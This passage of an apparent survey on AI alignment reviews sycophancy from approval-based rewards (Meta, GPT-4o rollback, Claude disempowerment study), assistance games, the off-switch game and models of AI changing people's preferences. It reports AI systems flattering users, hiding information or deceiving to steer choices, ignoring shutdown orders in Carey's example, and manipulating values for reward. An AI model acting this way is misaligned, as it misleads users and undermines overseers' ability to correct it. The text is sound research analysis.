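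The version with the small weight on hearts received 9.7% more hearts than the version with no weight on them, and the version with the large weight received 28% more. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. When the researchers pushed the reward for hearts too far, the model began ending conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both versions, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. Because the three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, the comparison is good evidence that this reward caused the changes. The changes were much milder than those in the simulations.

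According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model had started to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively.

The update included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to the chatbot's memory and the freshness of its training data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction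 heavily.

Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, but this trial measured approval, as the reward did, so it was unlikely to expose a model that had become better at winning approval. The users seemed to like the update, and the company's other evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and chose to trust the users' response.

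The episode shows that sycophancy can get through a leading developer's checks and reach the public. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs-up reward, because OpenAI changed several things at once and its account does not compare results with and without that reward. The account also does not describe the model singling out susceptible users.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

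Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for related harms in ordinary use of Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the researchers work. They define people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A conversation is disempowering if it moves someone in any of these directions. A change in behaviour alone does not count, nor does losing a skill the person doesn't need to judge or act well.

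A transcript seldom reveals someone's real values, so the study mainly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could disempower. The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger one rated the rest. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one severity level of a human's. Anthropic's summary of the study gives approximate rates:

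| Potential to distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In severe cases, Claude confirmed elaborate theories of persecution, passed judgment on users' partners, or wrote messages that people seemed to send word for word. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, compared with under 1% of those about software. Signs of actual harm were rarer, appearing in 0.048% of conversations for users' beliefs and 0.018% for their actions. These figures are probably underestimates because people may not come back to report a bad outcome.

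The researchers examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The share was below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their values or adopted a judgment that was not their own. These lower ratings are unsurprising, because expressions of regret were among the signs used to identify such cases. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave above-average ratings.

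A reward based directly on these ratings would tend to favour conversations with disempowering potential. The study cannot show that such a reward caused the behaviour, because it examined a finished product and did not compare training methods. People who leave ratings may also differ from other users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Users often asked for the verdicts and scripts, so their high ratings may partly reflect a wish to defer to someone else.

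The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores replies for use in training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model's scores to select among the answers. Selecting more strongly for high scores did not change the rate of disempowering replies much. A reward designed more carefully than raw thumbs-ups may therefore avoid encouraging the problem, but this one did not correct it.

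### What ratings measure, and when to ask for them

Users' approval is evidence of whether a chatbot helped them. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. At Meta, Han and colleagues generally found that helpfulness rose as hearts did, but safety fell. New users who gave hearts more often were also more likely to remain active in their second week, with 8% higher odds for each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of messages that got a heart. This is some evidence that they were satisfied, though people can also return to a product because they depend on it.

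Training on the ratings can destroy this information. Liang and colleagues demonstrated this with two versions of a shopping chatbot. A simulated customer rated the first version straight after the conversation, and the second only after seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether the television it bought had 8K. The outcome simulator had no access to the chatbot's sales talk, so exaggerated claims could not make the outcome look better.

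The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one version or the other. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after making a decision. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirements, and everyone rated the service again.

| Result for human shoppers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
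| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People's first ratings of the two versions were almost the same, although one left them much worse off. Higher first ratings tended to go with larger real benefits for the version trained on outcomes, but there was no significant relationship for the other version. Immediate ratings can therefore be a reasonable measure of a chatbot, but useless if it has learned to exploit them.

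This remedy suits shopping because the buyer soon finds out whether the television is what they needed. But someone who adopts a conspiracy theory may never discover the mistake, and the Claude users who acted on false beliefs were still pleased with their conversations. Waiting also fails if the chatbot has changed the person's standards for judging the outcome, as Alice's assistant did when it soothed her worries about healthy eating.

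## Assistants that share a person's unknown goal

Test scores and ratings are only proxies for what a person wants. In an assistance game, the AI instead shares the person's own reward and has to infer from their behavior what that reward depends on.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the standard version. It has these parts:

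- a set of possible states of the world, with a rule that gives the probability of each next state;
- one set of actions for the human and another for the assistant;
- a hidden parameter θ (theta), which describes what the human wants, never changes during the game, and is visible only to the human;
- one reward function, *R*(*s*, *h*, *a*; θ), which pays both players the same amount for the state *s*, the human's action *h* and the assistant's action *a*;
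- a starting probability for each combination of state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor, which can make later rewards count for less.

The assistant starts with probabilities for the human's possible goals, called its prior, and updates them as it watches the human act. Because they share the reward, the human also has a reason to teach the assistant. In one example from the paper, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The assistant then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

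Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. Making two staples earns 1.02, but the assistant then infers a strong preference and makes 90 more, for a total of 46.92. Making one of each earns only 1.00, but the assistant responds with 50 of each, and the total is 51. The human does best by making one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Someone working alone would have no reason to make one of each unless θ were exactly 0.5.

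### Watching or asking first

In an invented example, a person wants a Latin passage translated either word for word or into natural English. The assistant assigns a probability of 0.6 to the person wanting the word-for-word version. The right version is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing. Watching the person translate a sentence subtracts 0.5 for lost time and points to the right version 80% of the time. Asking subtracts 1 and reveals which version the person wants.

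| What the assistant does first | Chance of the right version | Expected shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Translates at once | 0.60 | 6.0 |
| Watches | 0.80 | 7.5 |
| Asks | 1.00 | 9.0 |

Asking is better than translating immediately if the question lowers the reward by less than 4. If the assistant were already 95% sure, translating immediately would earn 9.5, and it should not ask. The designer doesn't need to add a bonus for asking questions, because the shared reward already includes the penalty for asking and the value of the answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a reward of this form, the value of the goal minus a penalty for both parties' actions, to decide when an assistant should ask a user what they meant.

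### Why changing the goal earns nothing

Suppose the assistant talks someone who wanted a word-for-word translation into accepting natural English. The reward still depends on the original θ, so the assistant earns 0 instead of 10, just as persuasion earned nothing under measure (b) in the earlier Latin example. No action can alter θ, so the assistant has no control incentive over it. The assistant also gains nothing by leaving the person satisfied but mistaken.

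This protection depends entirely on the assumption that θ is fixed, and goals that change under influence need a different analysis. Even when θ is fixed, the assistant can gain by influencing what the person believes and does, whenever that leads to a better result according to θ.

### A reason to leave the off switch alone

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a small assistance game to work out when an assistant would let a person switch it off. The assistant has a plan worth *U* to the person, but it does not know *U*. It can carry out the plan immediately, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the plan and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

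Say the plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 and a 30% chance of being worth −15. Acting immediately is worth 7 − 4.5 = 2.5 on average. A person who knows *U* will allow the good plan and stop the bad one, so waiting and leaving the switch alone is worth 7 on average, 4.5 more than acting immediately.

The general theorem shows that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person allows the plan exactly when *U* is at least 0. Waiting is strictly better if the assistant also gives some probability to *U* being positive and some to *U* being negative.

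The result weakens when people make mistakes. If the person in the example makes the wrong decision in a fraction *e* of cases, waiting is worth 7 − 11.5*e*, which drops below 2.5 once *e* exceeds 39%. If the assistant were 95% sure the plan was good, it would bypass the person at an error rate of about 7%. An assistant that is certain of *U* has nothing to learn by waiting, so any chance of human error is a reason not to wait. Bypassing the person is sometimes the right behaviour. The researchers point out that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

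An assistant that is too uncertain is of little use, so designers can't simply maximize its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows faster when the assistant has more actions to choose from. Their model also makes the person's decision the only source of information about *U*. If the assistant had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

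Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the game for arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and found that the assistant's choice depends on just five statistics. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proved that when the person's rationality is limited, an assistant will stay under supervision only if it models its own uncertainty about what the person wants. The paper also pointed out that someone who has to choose between two options they cannot compare may choose differently on different days. This looks like irrationality to the assistant, which weakens its reason to defer.

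### Doing the task for the person

A shared reward does not stop the assistant from replacing the person. If the person values only the outcome, the assistant's best policy is to do whatever it can do better or with less effort than the person, even if that is the whole task.

The reward function can represent a person's wish to do the work themselves, because it takes both players' actions as inputs. But the designer has to include that wish among the possible values of θ. If θ covers only the style of the translation, the game cannot represent a person who wants to learn Latin, and the assistant will not discover that wish no matter how long it watches.

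### Limiting what the person sees

The assistant may also hide information from the person. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues studied games in which one or both players may not see everything. They count an action as interference if the assistant could have taken another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward that gave the person strictly more information.

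In some of these games, sharing the person's goal gives the assistant a reason to be open. For example, suppose the assistant installs software on a machine that keeps no log, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, the person should not run it, and both players get 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, the person runs the experiment only after a successful installation, and both get 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore reveals its own failures, whereas training on human feedback can reward hiding them. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant has no private information, there is always an optimal pair of policies without interference.

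They also found three reasons why an assistant with the right goal might interfere:

| Reason | Example | What removes the reason |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant knows something the person does not | It hides incompatible software versions from a list | It can tell the person directly |
| It needs to learn the person's preference | It misrepresents a choice and watches what the person picks | Both can communicate freely |
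| The person makes mistakes | It shows a short summary instead of the full manual | The person chooses optimally |

Hiding incompatible versions helps the person avoid a bad installation. If the assistant has no other way to share what it knows, every optimal pair of policies in this example involves hiding something. A person who knows that the assistant removes only incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for a whole policy, and prove that there is always an optimal pair that avoids it at that level. The theorem is less reassuring when the person doesn't know how the assistant filters the list, because they may conclude that the missing versions don't exist.

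In the second example, the person must choose between two computers built for ordinary processing. The assistant makes one look like a machine with graphics processors. The person picks a favourite, and the assistant uses that choice when it later chooses a machine on the person's behalf. The deception helps because this person chooses whatever looks best at the moment and never picks a worse option to send a signal. If the two could communicate freely, the deception would be unnecessary, but in practice explanations take time and people misunderstand them.

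The third reason depends on human error. A person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual shows which setting is better and by how much. The summary shows only which is better, so a person who reads it values the better setting at the average, 4. In the model, people make more mistakes when the difference is small. They choose the better setting with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the difference in value they expect. With the manual, they choose correctly 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is 7, for an average reward of 3.86. With the summary, they choose correctly 98% of the time, for an average reward of 3.93.

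The summary leaves the person slightly better off, but this kind of interference exploits a predictable weakness in their decisions and is justified only if the assistant has judged that weakness correctly. In a simulation with five products, the person saw one of two qualities for each product. The assistant knew the other quality for two of them and could hide products before the person chose. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, effectively making the choice itself. With a more reliable person, hiding too many products destroyed useful information. An assistant that underestimates people would therefore tend to hide too much. Hiding options to change someone's choice is also steering if they did not ask for it, even when it benefits them. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose interference and let users override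 it.

### When the assistant starts with the wrong assumptions

The off-switch theorem requires the assistant to have correct probabilities for what the person wants. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which it does not. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action yields 2 − 52θ and a safe one yields 1, so the risky action is slightly better if θ is 0 but yields −50 if θ is 1. In 10% of cases, a programming error flips a sign and the assistant calculates 2 + 52θ instead.

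The faulty assistant prefers the risky action whatever it learns about θ. It also ignores an order to shut down, because it calculates that continuing will earn 2 or 54 and shutting down will earn 0. The assistant is faulty and θ = 1 in 5% of cases, which reduces the average reward by 2.5. The person can never earn more than 2 in this game, so the average is negative whatever orders they give.

Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same failure. If the assistant gives the person's true goal a probability of 0, no evidence will raise it. An assistant that wrongly rules out any harm from its plan likewise expects no benefit from waiting for permission.

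Forcing the assistant to obey shutdown orders restores the average reward in Carey's example to 0.9. However, a faulty assistant will avoid the shutdown button if it can reach its goal by a route where the button doesn't work. Compensating the assistant for the reward it would lose by shutting down solves this problem if the detour slightly reduces its reward, but not if the detour increases it even slightly. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can check separately, within a system that has no incentive to remove it. He thinks it quite feasible to describe such a system within an assistance game.

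One reply is that designers should represent the assistant's uncertainty accurately, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already advised. Carey answers that this would mean allowing for everything that could possibly matter, which is computationally intractable.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) offers a partial solution that changes how the assistant interprets people's actions. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the person knows which. At one point, shape A requires the next block to go at the side, while shape B allows it at the side or on top. The person wants A, but the robot gives A a probability of only 0.25. A block at the side raises this to 0.4, because that move is twice as likely if the person wants A. B is still more likely, so the robot completes B. It would also complete B if the person placed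 the block on top, so the person has no way to correct the robot.

Lazarski and Fisac's robot instead assumes that the person chooses moves to inform it. Someone who wanted B could have made that clear by placing the block on top, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean A. Lazarski and Fisac prove that in games where goals and actions can be matched unambiguously like this, the robot learns the goal in one step, however strongly its prior favoured the wrong one. The true goal must still be on the robot's list of possibilities, and the method would not correct a sign error in the reward function.

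### Learning to play the game

Finding the best policies for an assistance game takes a lot of computation, which confined early work to very small examples. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the complexity by an exponential factor and removed the requirement that the human be perfectly rational. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) gave the first efficient algorithms with proven guarantees for a human and an assistant who learn to cooperate over many rounds.

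In each round, the human sees the current preference and acts, the assistant responds to that action, and both receive the same reward. The algorithms guarantee 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the total reward that the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight, would have earned, minus a shortfall called regret. Over *T* rounds, regret grows roughly as *T*^(3/4), or as √*T* if the human and assistant start with a shared code for signalling. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the average regret after 10,000 rounds would be 0.1 per round without the code and 0.01 with it. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction with similarly shrinking average regret unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are the same, which most theorists doubt.

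In the model, the person's preference may change from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins, so the assistant cannot influence what the person wants next. The researchers also prove that the guarantee fails if an opponent can choose each preference in response to earlier rounds. With three possible preferences and only two signals, such an opponent can make any pair of learners lose at least a sixth of the maximum reward per round, on average. This result covers the worst case and does not model gradual persuasion, so it does not show that an assistant would manipulate anyone.

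The assistant in this model also sees the reward after each round. With real people, an assistant would probably have to rely on a rating or some other stand-in again.

### Building houses in Minecraft

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a much larger problem, in which an assistant helps someone build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft. Only the person can see the blueprint. There are more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each incorrect change.

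A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Most of the assistant's early changes were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The shared reward was the same for a correct block whoever placed it. The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which helped slightly, but they warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant could gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

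AssistanceZero, the paper's own method, trains a neural network to predict both the blueprint and the person's next action, then uses these predictions to plan ahead during training. The assistant trained with a simulated person that combined planning with imitation of five real players, recorded over 18 sessions.

| Assistant | House completed | Simulated person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
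|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained on the assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study with real people, each participant built the same house five times: once for practice, then alone and with each of three assistants in random order. Participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections, such as when someone removed one or two wrong blocks and it removed others like them.

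These results show that assistance games can produce useful help on a fairly complex task, but not that the method beats training on approval. The researchers found that kind of training hard to apply here and compared their assistant only with imitation. The blueprint was also fixed, so the assistant could not influence the goal. The score would not reflect any disappointment a participant felt at having a quarter of the house built for them.

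Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way. One language model would play a user with a written task that the assistant cannot see, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant that convinced the simulated user that a faulty program worked could still fail hidden tests. The written task would stay fixed, but what a real user wants may change during a conversation.

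## Assistants that can change what a person wants

An assistance game assumes that θ, which describes what a person wants, never changes. In reality, people's wants do change, and technology is one of the causes. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a randomised study from before the 2018 US election in which people who lost access to Facebook became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. An assistant that can affect θ could get more reward by changing what the person wants, which the assistance game rules out. Carroll and colleagues, whose 2024 paper introduced Alice and her unhealthy diet, analysed the incentives this creates and compared eight ways of scoring such an assistant.

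### A decision process with changing rewards

Reinforcement learning usually relies on a model called a Markov decision process, which has states, actions, a rule for what happens next and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, with five parts:

- *S*, the possible states of the world;
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person, where each θ covers anything that affects the person's judgments, including preferences, beliefs and emotions;
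- *A*, the AI's possible actions;
- *T*(*s′*, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), the probability that action *a* leads to world state *s′* and cognitive state θ′, starting from *s* and θ;
- *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*; θ), the value that the person in cognitive state θ puts on a step from *s* to *s′* through action *a*.

The AI's action now affects θ′ as well as *s′*. A single step can also have several values, because a person may judge it differently before and after a change of mind.

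For any single θ, one can find the policies with the highest expected total of *R* over the horizon of *H* steps. A case is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best for every θ the person could reach. An assistance game is hard because the assistant does not know θ. More information would not settle a normatively ambiguous case, because the model already specifies every θ and every way of changing it. The designer still has to decide which θ to use when judging policies.

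### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, and doing nothing lets him return to his original values. The two versions of Bob value each step as follows:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

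Original Bob never wants to see the material, even if he becomes a believer, but converted Bob always wants to see it, even if he stops believing. It is therefore unclear which preference should be followed.

Suppose the designer scores each step by the values Bob has at that moment. The first act of influence scores −100, because Bob still has his original values. Every later one scores 100, so over *H* steps influence totals −100 + 100(*H* − 1), or 100(*H* − 2). Doing nothing totals 10*H*. With two steps, doing nothing scores higher, 20 to 0. With three, influence scores higher, 100 to 30, and over ten steps the gap grows to 800 to 100.

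Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning use roughly this rule, since a click reflects what a user wants at that moment. Clicks and time spent also don't always reflect enjoyment. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes long-running studies at the UK government's AI Security Institute in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. A system rewarded for engagement would have received more reward for the extra use.

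### Locking in the original values

An obvious fix is to score everything by Bob's initial values. Doing nothing then totals 10*H* and influencing him totals −100*H*, so the AI leaves him alone.

But Bob may already be a conspiracy theorist when he gets the assistant. By his initial values, showing him more theories totals 100*H*. If he stops being a conspiracy theorist, the best policy by those values is to convert him again, whatever he says at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Periodically asking people for their values again may not break the lock-in, because once converted, Bob will ask for more conspiracy theories. The researchers describe a similar risk for a therapy chatbot that learns its reward from a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, though the user might have come to question them without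 it.

Scoring by initial values can also reward the AI for changing them. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his assistant could motivate him to, and it should if judged by his initial values. Once he is a poet, he hates the life. The assistant keeps encouraging him even though each further step as a poet scores −10 by his new values.

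Derek would have welcomed the encouragement at the start, so not all influence is an imposition. It is harder to say whether the encouragement was good for him. Carroll and colleagues judge it undesirable but allow that readers may disagree, and someone who thinks a hard life in pursuit of an ambition is worth living might well do so.

Their clearest case of welcome influence is Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The assistant can persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor would prefer whichever career the assistant led to, but both before and after the choice, Taylor would consider staying stuck the worst outcome. A rule against all influence would prevent the assistant from helping Taylor avoid that outcome.

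### Eight ways to score the assistant

Two more examples help distinguish the eight objectives. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes nudges when she is tired, but exercise energises her, and she then wants the trainer to nudge her even on days when she is tired and would object. In the clickbait example, a misleading headline pleases a reader briefly but leaves them disillusioned, which lowers the value of later recommendations.

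In the table, θ₀ is the person's cognitive state at the start, θₜ is their state at step *t*, and θ_H is their state at the end. *R*(θ) is the value of a step as judged from state θ, and Σ is the sum over all steps.

| Objective | Rule | Influence it rewards or forbids | Example that defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Maximise Σ *R*(θₜ) | Rewards a shift to values that are easier to satisfy | Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist |
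| Final reward | Maximise Σ *R*(θ_H) | Rewards any change the person approves of afterwards | Bob, even with a single step |
| Initial reward | Maximise Σ *R*(θ₀) | Rewards whatever serves the starting values | Converted Bob stays converted; Derek is miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Judge each step by the values the person would have had by then without the AI | Gives no credit for values better than those | Derek, who would have stayed ambitious |
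| Constrained real-time reward | Maximise Σ *R*(θₜ) without altering how θ would have developed | Forbids all influence on θ | Diana never gets a nudge |
| Myopic reward | Maximise *R*(θₜ) one step at a time | Ignores later gains from influence, and later harm | Clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Maximise Σ *R*(θ\*) for one chosen θ\* | Rewards whatever serves θ\* | Derek, if θ\* is his ambition |
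| ParetoUD | Choose an efficient policy that every θ rates at least as high as doing nothing | Allows only influence to which no θ objects | Diana again, because tired Diana objects |

The natural shifts rule gives each θ a weight equal to its probability at that step if the AI did nothing:

Σₜ Σ_θ *P*(θₜ = θ | AI does nothing) × *R*(θ)

It permits ordinary growing up, which initial reward may prevent. It does not permit the help that people seek from a teacher or therapist to change faster or further than they would alone. The constrained rule is even stricter, and in most of the paper's examples the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

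Several of these rules resemble existing methods, though Carroll and colleagues stress that the matches depend on simplifying assumptions. When people rate a chatbot's reply after reading it, the reply has already affected them, much as under final reward. This creates an incentive to flatter, as it did in the experiments with user ratings. The same training can equally be described as myopic if each reply is treated as a single step.

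Privileged reward covers proposals to follow what a person would want if they were better informed and thought more clearly. Designers have to guess what that idealised person would want, because they can't ask them. If designers could identify those wants, and following them led to good behaviour, the objective would have no flaws.

The paper proposes ParetoUD, where UD stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy qualifies if its expected total reward is at least that of doing nothing for every reachable θ. The rule then excludes any qualifying policy if another one does better for some θ and no worse for any other. In Taylor's case, it allows persuasion towards either career. Each of the other seven objectives can leave at least one version of a person worse off, by their own judgment, than with no AI.

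The drawback of that guarantee is that a policy is ruled out if it fails under even one θ. The reachable states include any that the AI could bring about, so converted Bob can veto a policy even if he would exist only as a result of manipulation. Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. Carroll and colleagues concede that it is conservative, and suggest that if an AI can do nothing that is unambiguously good, developers should reconsider whether to build it.

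### How the horizon changes the incentive

Some researchers had recommended shortening the horizon, which looks like a simpler safeguard. Others had found harmful influence at a horizon of one step, or had removed an incentive by lengthening the horizon. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these findings by separating three effects.

A short horizon can make some kinds of influence impossible. If persuading someone takes ten steps, a system trained on five-step episodes never gets to do it. A short horizon can also make influence not worthwhile, as with Bob, whose conversion brings a loss of 100 at first and needs three steps to make up for it. The paper proves a general version of this result for real-time reward, in a predictable world where the AI can permanently change a person's values. If the best average reward per step is higher after the change than without it, influence becomes optimal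 once the horizon is long enough, because the initial loss is spread over more steps.

The third effect works in the opposite direction, since a short horizon can hide the harm that influence does later. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click will choose clickbait, whereas one with a longer horizon also accounts for readers becoming disillusioned. YouTube successfully tested longer horizons, partly for this reason. Even with a longer horizon, a system that can identify the last step of an episode gains by showing clickbait then, because it has no later reward to lose.

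One of the paper's examples combines all three effects. The AI must commit at the start to either influencing the person or doing nothing. Influence takes two steps, each with a reward of -10. The reward is then 9, then 8, and falls by one at every further step. Doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step.

| Horizon | Total from influence | Total from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 4 | 5 |
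| 6 steps | 10 | 6 |
| 15 steps | 19 | 15 |
| 16 steps | 15 | 16 |

With a horizon of one step, the AI cannot change the person's values. With 2 to 5 steps it can, but doing so lowers its reward. Influence is optimal at horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but not at any longer horizon. A designer who checked only horizons of 5 and 16 would have missed the problem.

Real systems can influence people in many ways, each with its own thresholds. Lengthening a recommender's horizon might eliminate clickbait but also let the system learn to addict its users. It is still unclear how often deployed recommenders have learned such long-term strategies.

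It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. Suppose a video site chooses each recommendation without planning the later ones, but picks the video it predicts will lead to the most viewing over the whole session. It then retrains its predictions on the results and repeats the process. Carroll and colleagues show that, with accurate enough predictions, this process leads to the same policy as planning over the whole session. A site could thus acquire the incentives of a long horizon without anyone deciding to use one.

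### How much depends on the numbers

A fair objection is that Bob's result depends on the numbers chosen. If converted Bob valued conspiracy theories at 10 per step instead of 100, influencing him would yield a total of 10*H* − 110. This is always less than the 10*H* from doing nothing, so an assistant maximising real-time reward would leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues reply that they chose values that people in those states might plausibly report if asked.

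Another sceptic might accept the numbers and conclude that the AI ought to convert Bob, since he gains far more satisfaction than he loses. This assumes that satisfaction adds up over time and that a score of 100 from converted Bob is on the same scale as a score of 10 from original Bob. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. The two Bobs cannot settle the scale themselves, because if original Bob made his objection stronger in proportion to the horizon, converted Bob could raise his own scores in response, and this could continue without end.

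A further example makes real-time reward look worse. Before a change of values, a person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Afterwards, they rate inaction at 25 and influence at 20, so they prefer inaction by the same margin before and after the change. Over ten steps, inaction totals 50. An AI that influences the person for nine steps and stops at the tenth collects 0, then 20 eight times, then 25, for a total of 185. It has overridden a preference that never changed, because the person gives higher scores in the new state.

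The sceptics' point about scale is therefore a stronger objection to real-time reward than to the paper. The two Bobs would prefer different policies even if one of them multiplied all his scores by a thousand, so their disagreement does not depend on comparing scores. ParetoUD also avoids the comparison, because it checks each θ separately.

### Good and bad influence with the same structure

Bob's case and Diana's have the same numbers, actions and transitions. Many people would still say that the AI should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. If they are right, no general rule that uses only the five parts of a DR-MDP can be right in both cases. A designer can write a separate rule for each, but an assistant that talks to people about everything will meet far too many such cases for that.

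One reply is that the model leaves out the difference that matters between Bob and Diana. Bob has presumably come to believe false things, while Diana has gained energy. A designer could score every step as the person would judge it if their beliefs were accurate, which would lower the score for converting Bob but not for exercise. Carroll and colleagues mention this option but expect it to be very hard to separate beliefs from moods, habits and preferences, which current methods for learning rewards do not do.

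The model also cannot directly represent what people think about being changed. Its reward functions score actions, so it can represent that tired Diana dislikes nudges, but not that she would accept a change made through honest encouragement and reject the same change made through shaming. The paper suggests adding such judgments in future work. The comparison of Bob and Diana is strong evidence against a universal formula based on a description this coarse, but it does not show that one based on a richer description would fail.

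A more practical difficulty is defining "doing nothing", which natural shifts, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all use as their baseline. The meaning is fairly clear for a personal trainer, but a news feed has to show something, and any selection may influence the reader. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

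### Philosophical work on changing selves

Philosophers considered these questions before AI researchers did, and Carroll and colleagues survey their answers. Parfit described a "present-aim theory", similar to initial reward, on which people should act on the aims they have now and give no special weight to later ones. Edna Ullmann-Margalit doubted that anyone can be rational about a decision that changes who they are, because the decision also changes the standards they would judge it by. L. A. Paul argued for a similar conclusion.

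Richard Pettigrew is more optimistic and proposes taking a weighted average of the values of a person's different selves. If original Bob's values get weight *w*, the weighted averages of the scores in Bob's table are 100 − 200*w* per step for constant influence and 110*w* − 100 for doing nothing. Doing nothing scores higher only if *w* is above about 0.65. The method gives a definite answer once someone has chosen the weight, but the table provides no basis for choosing 0.7 over 0.6. Carroll and colleagues add that a person who reconsidered the weights at each decision could end up with inconsistent plans.

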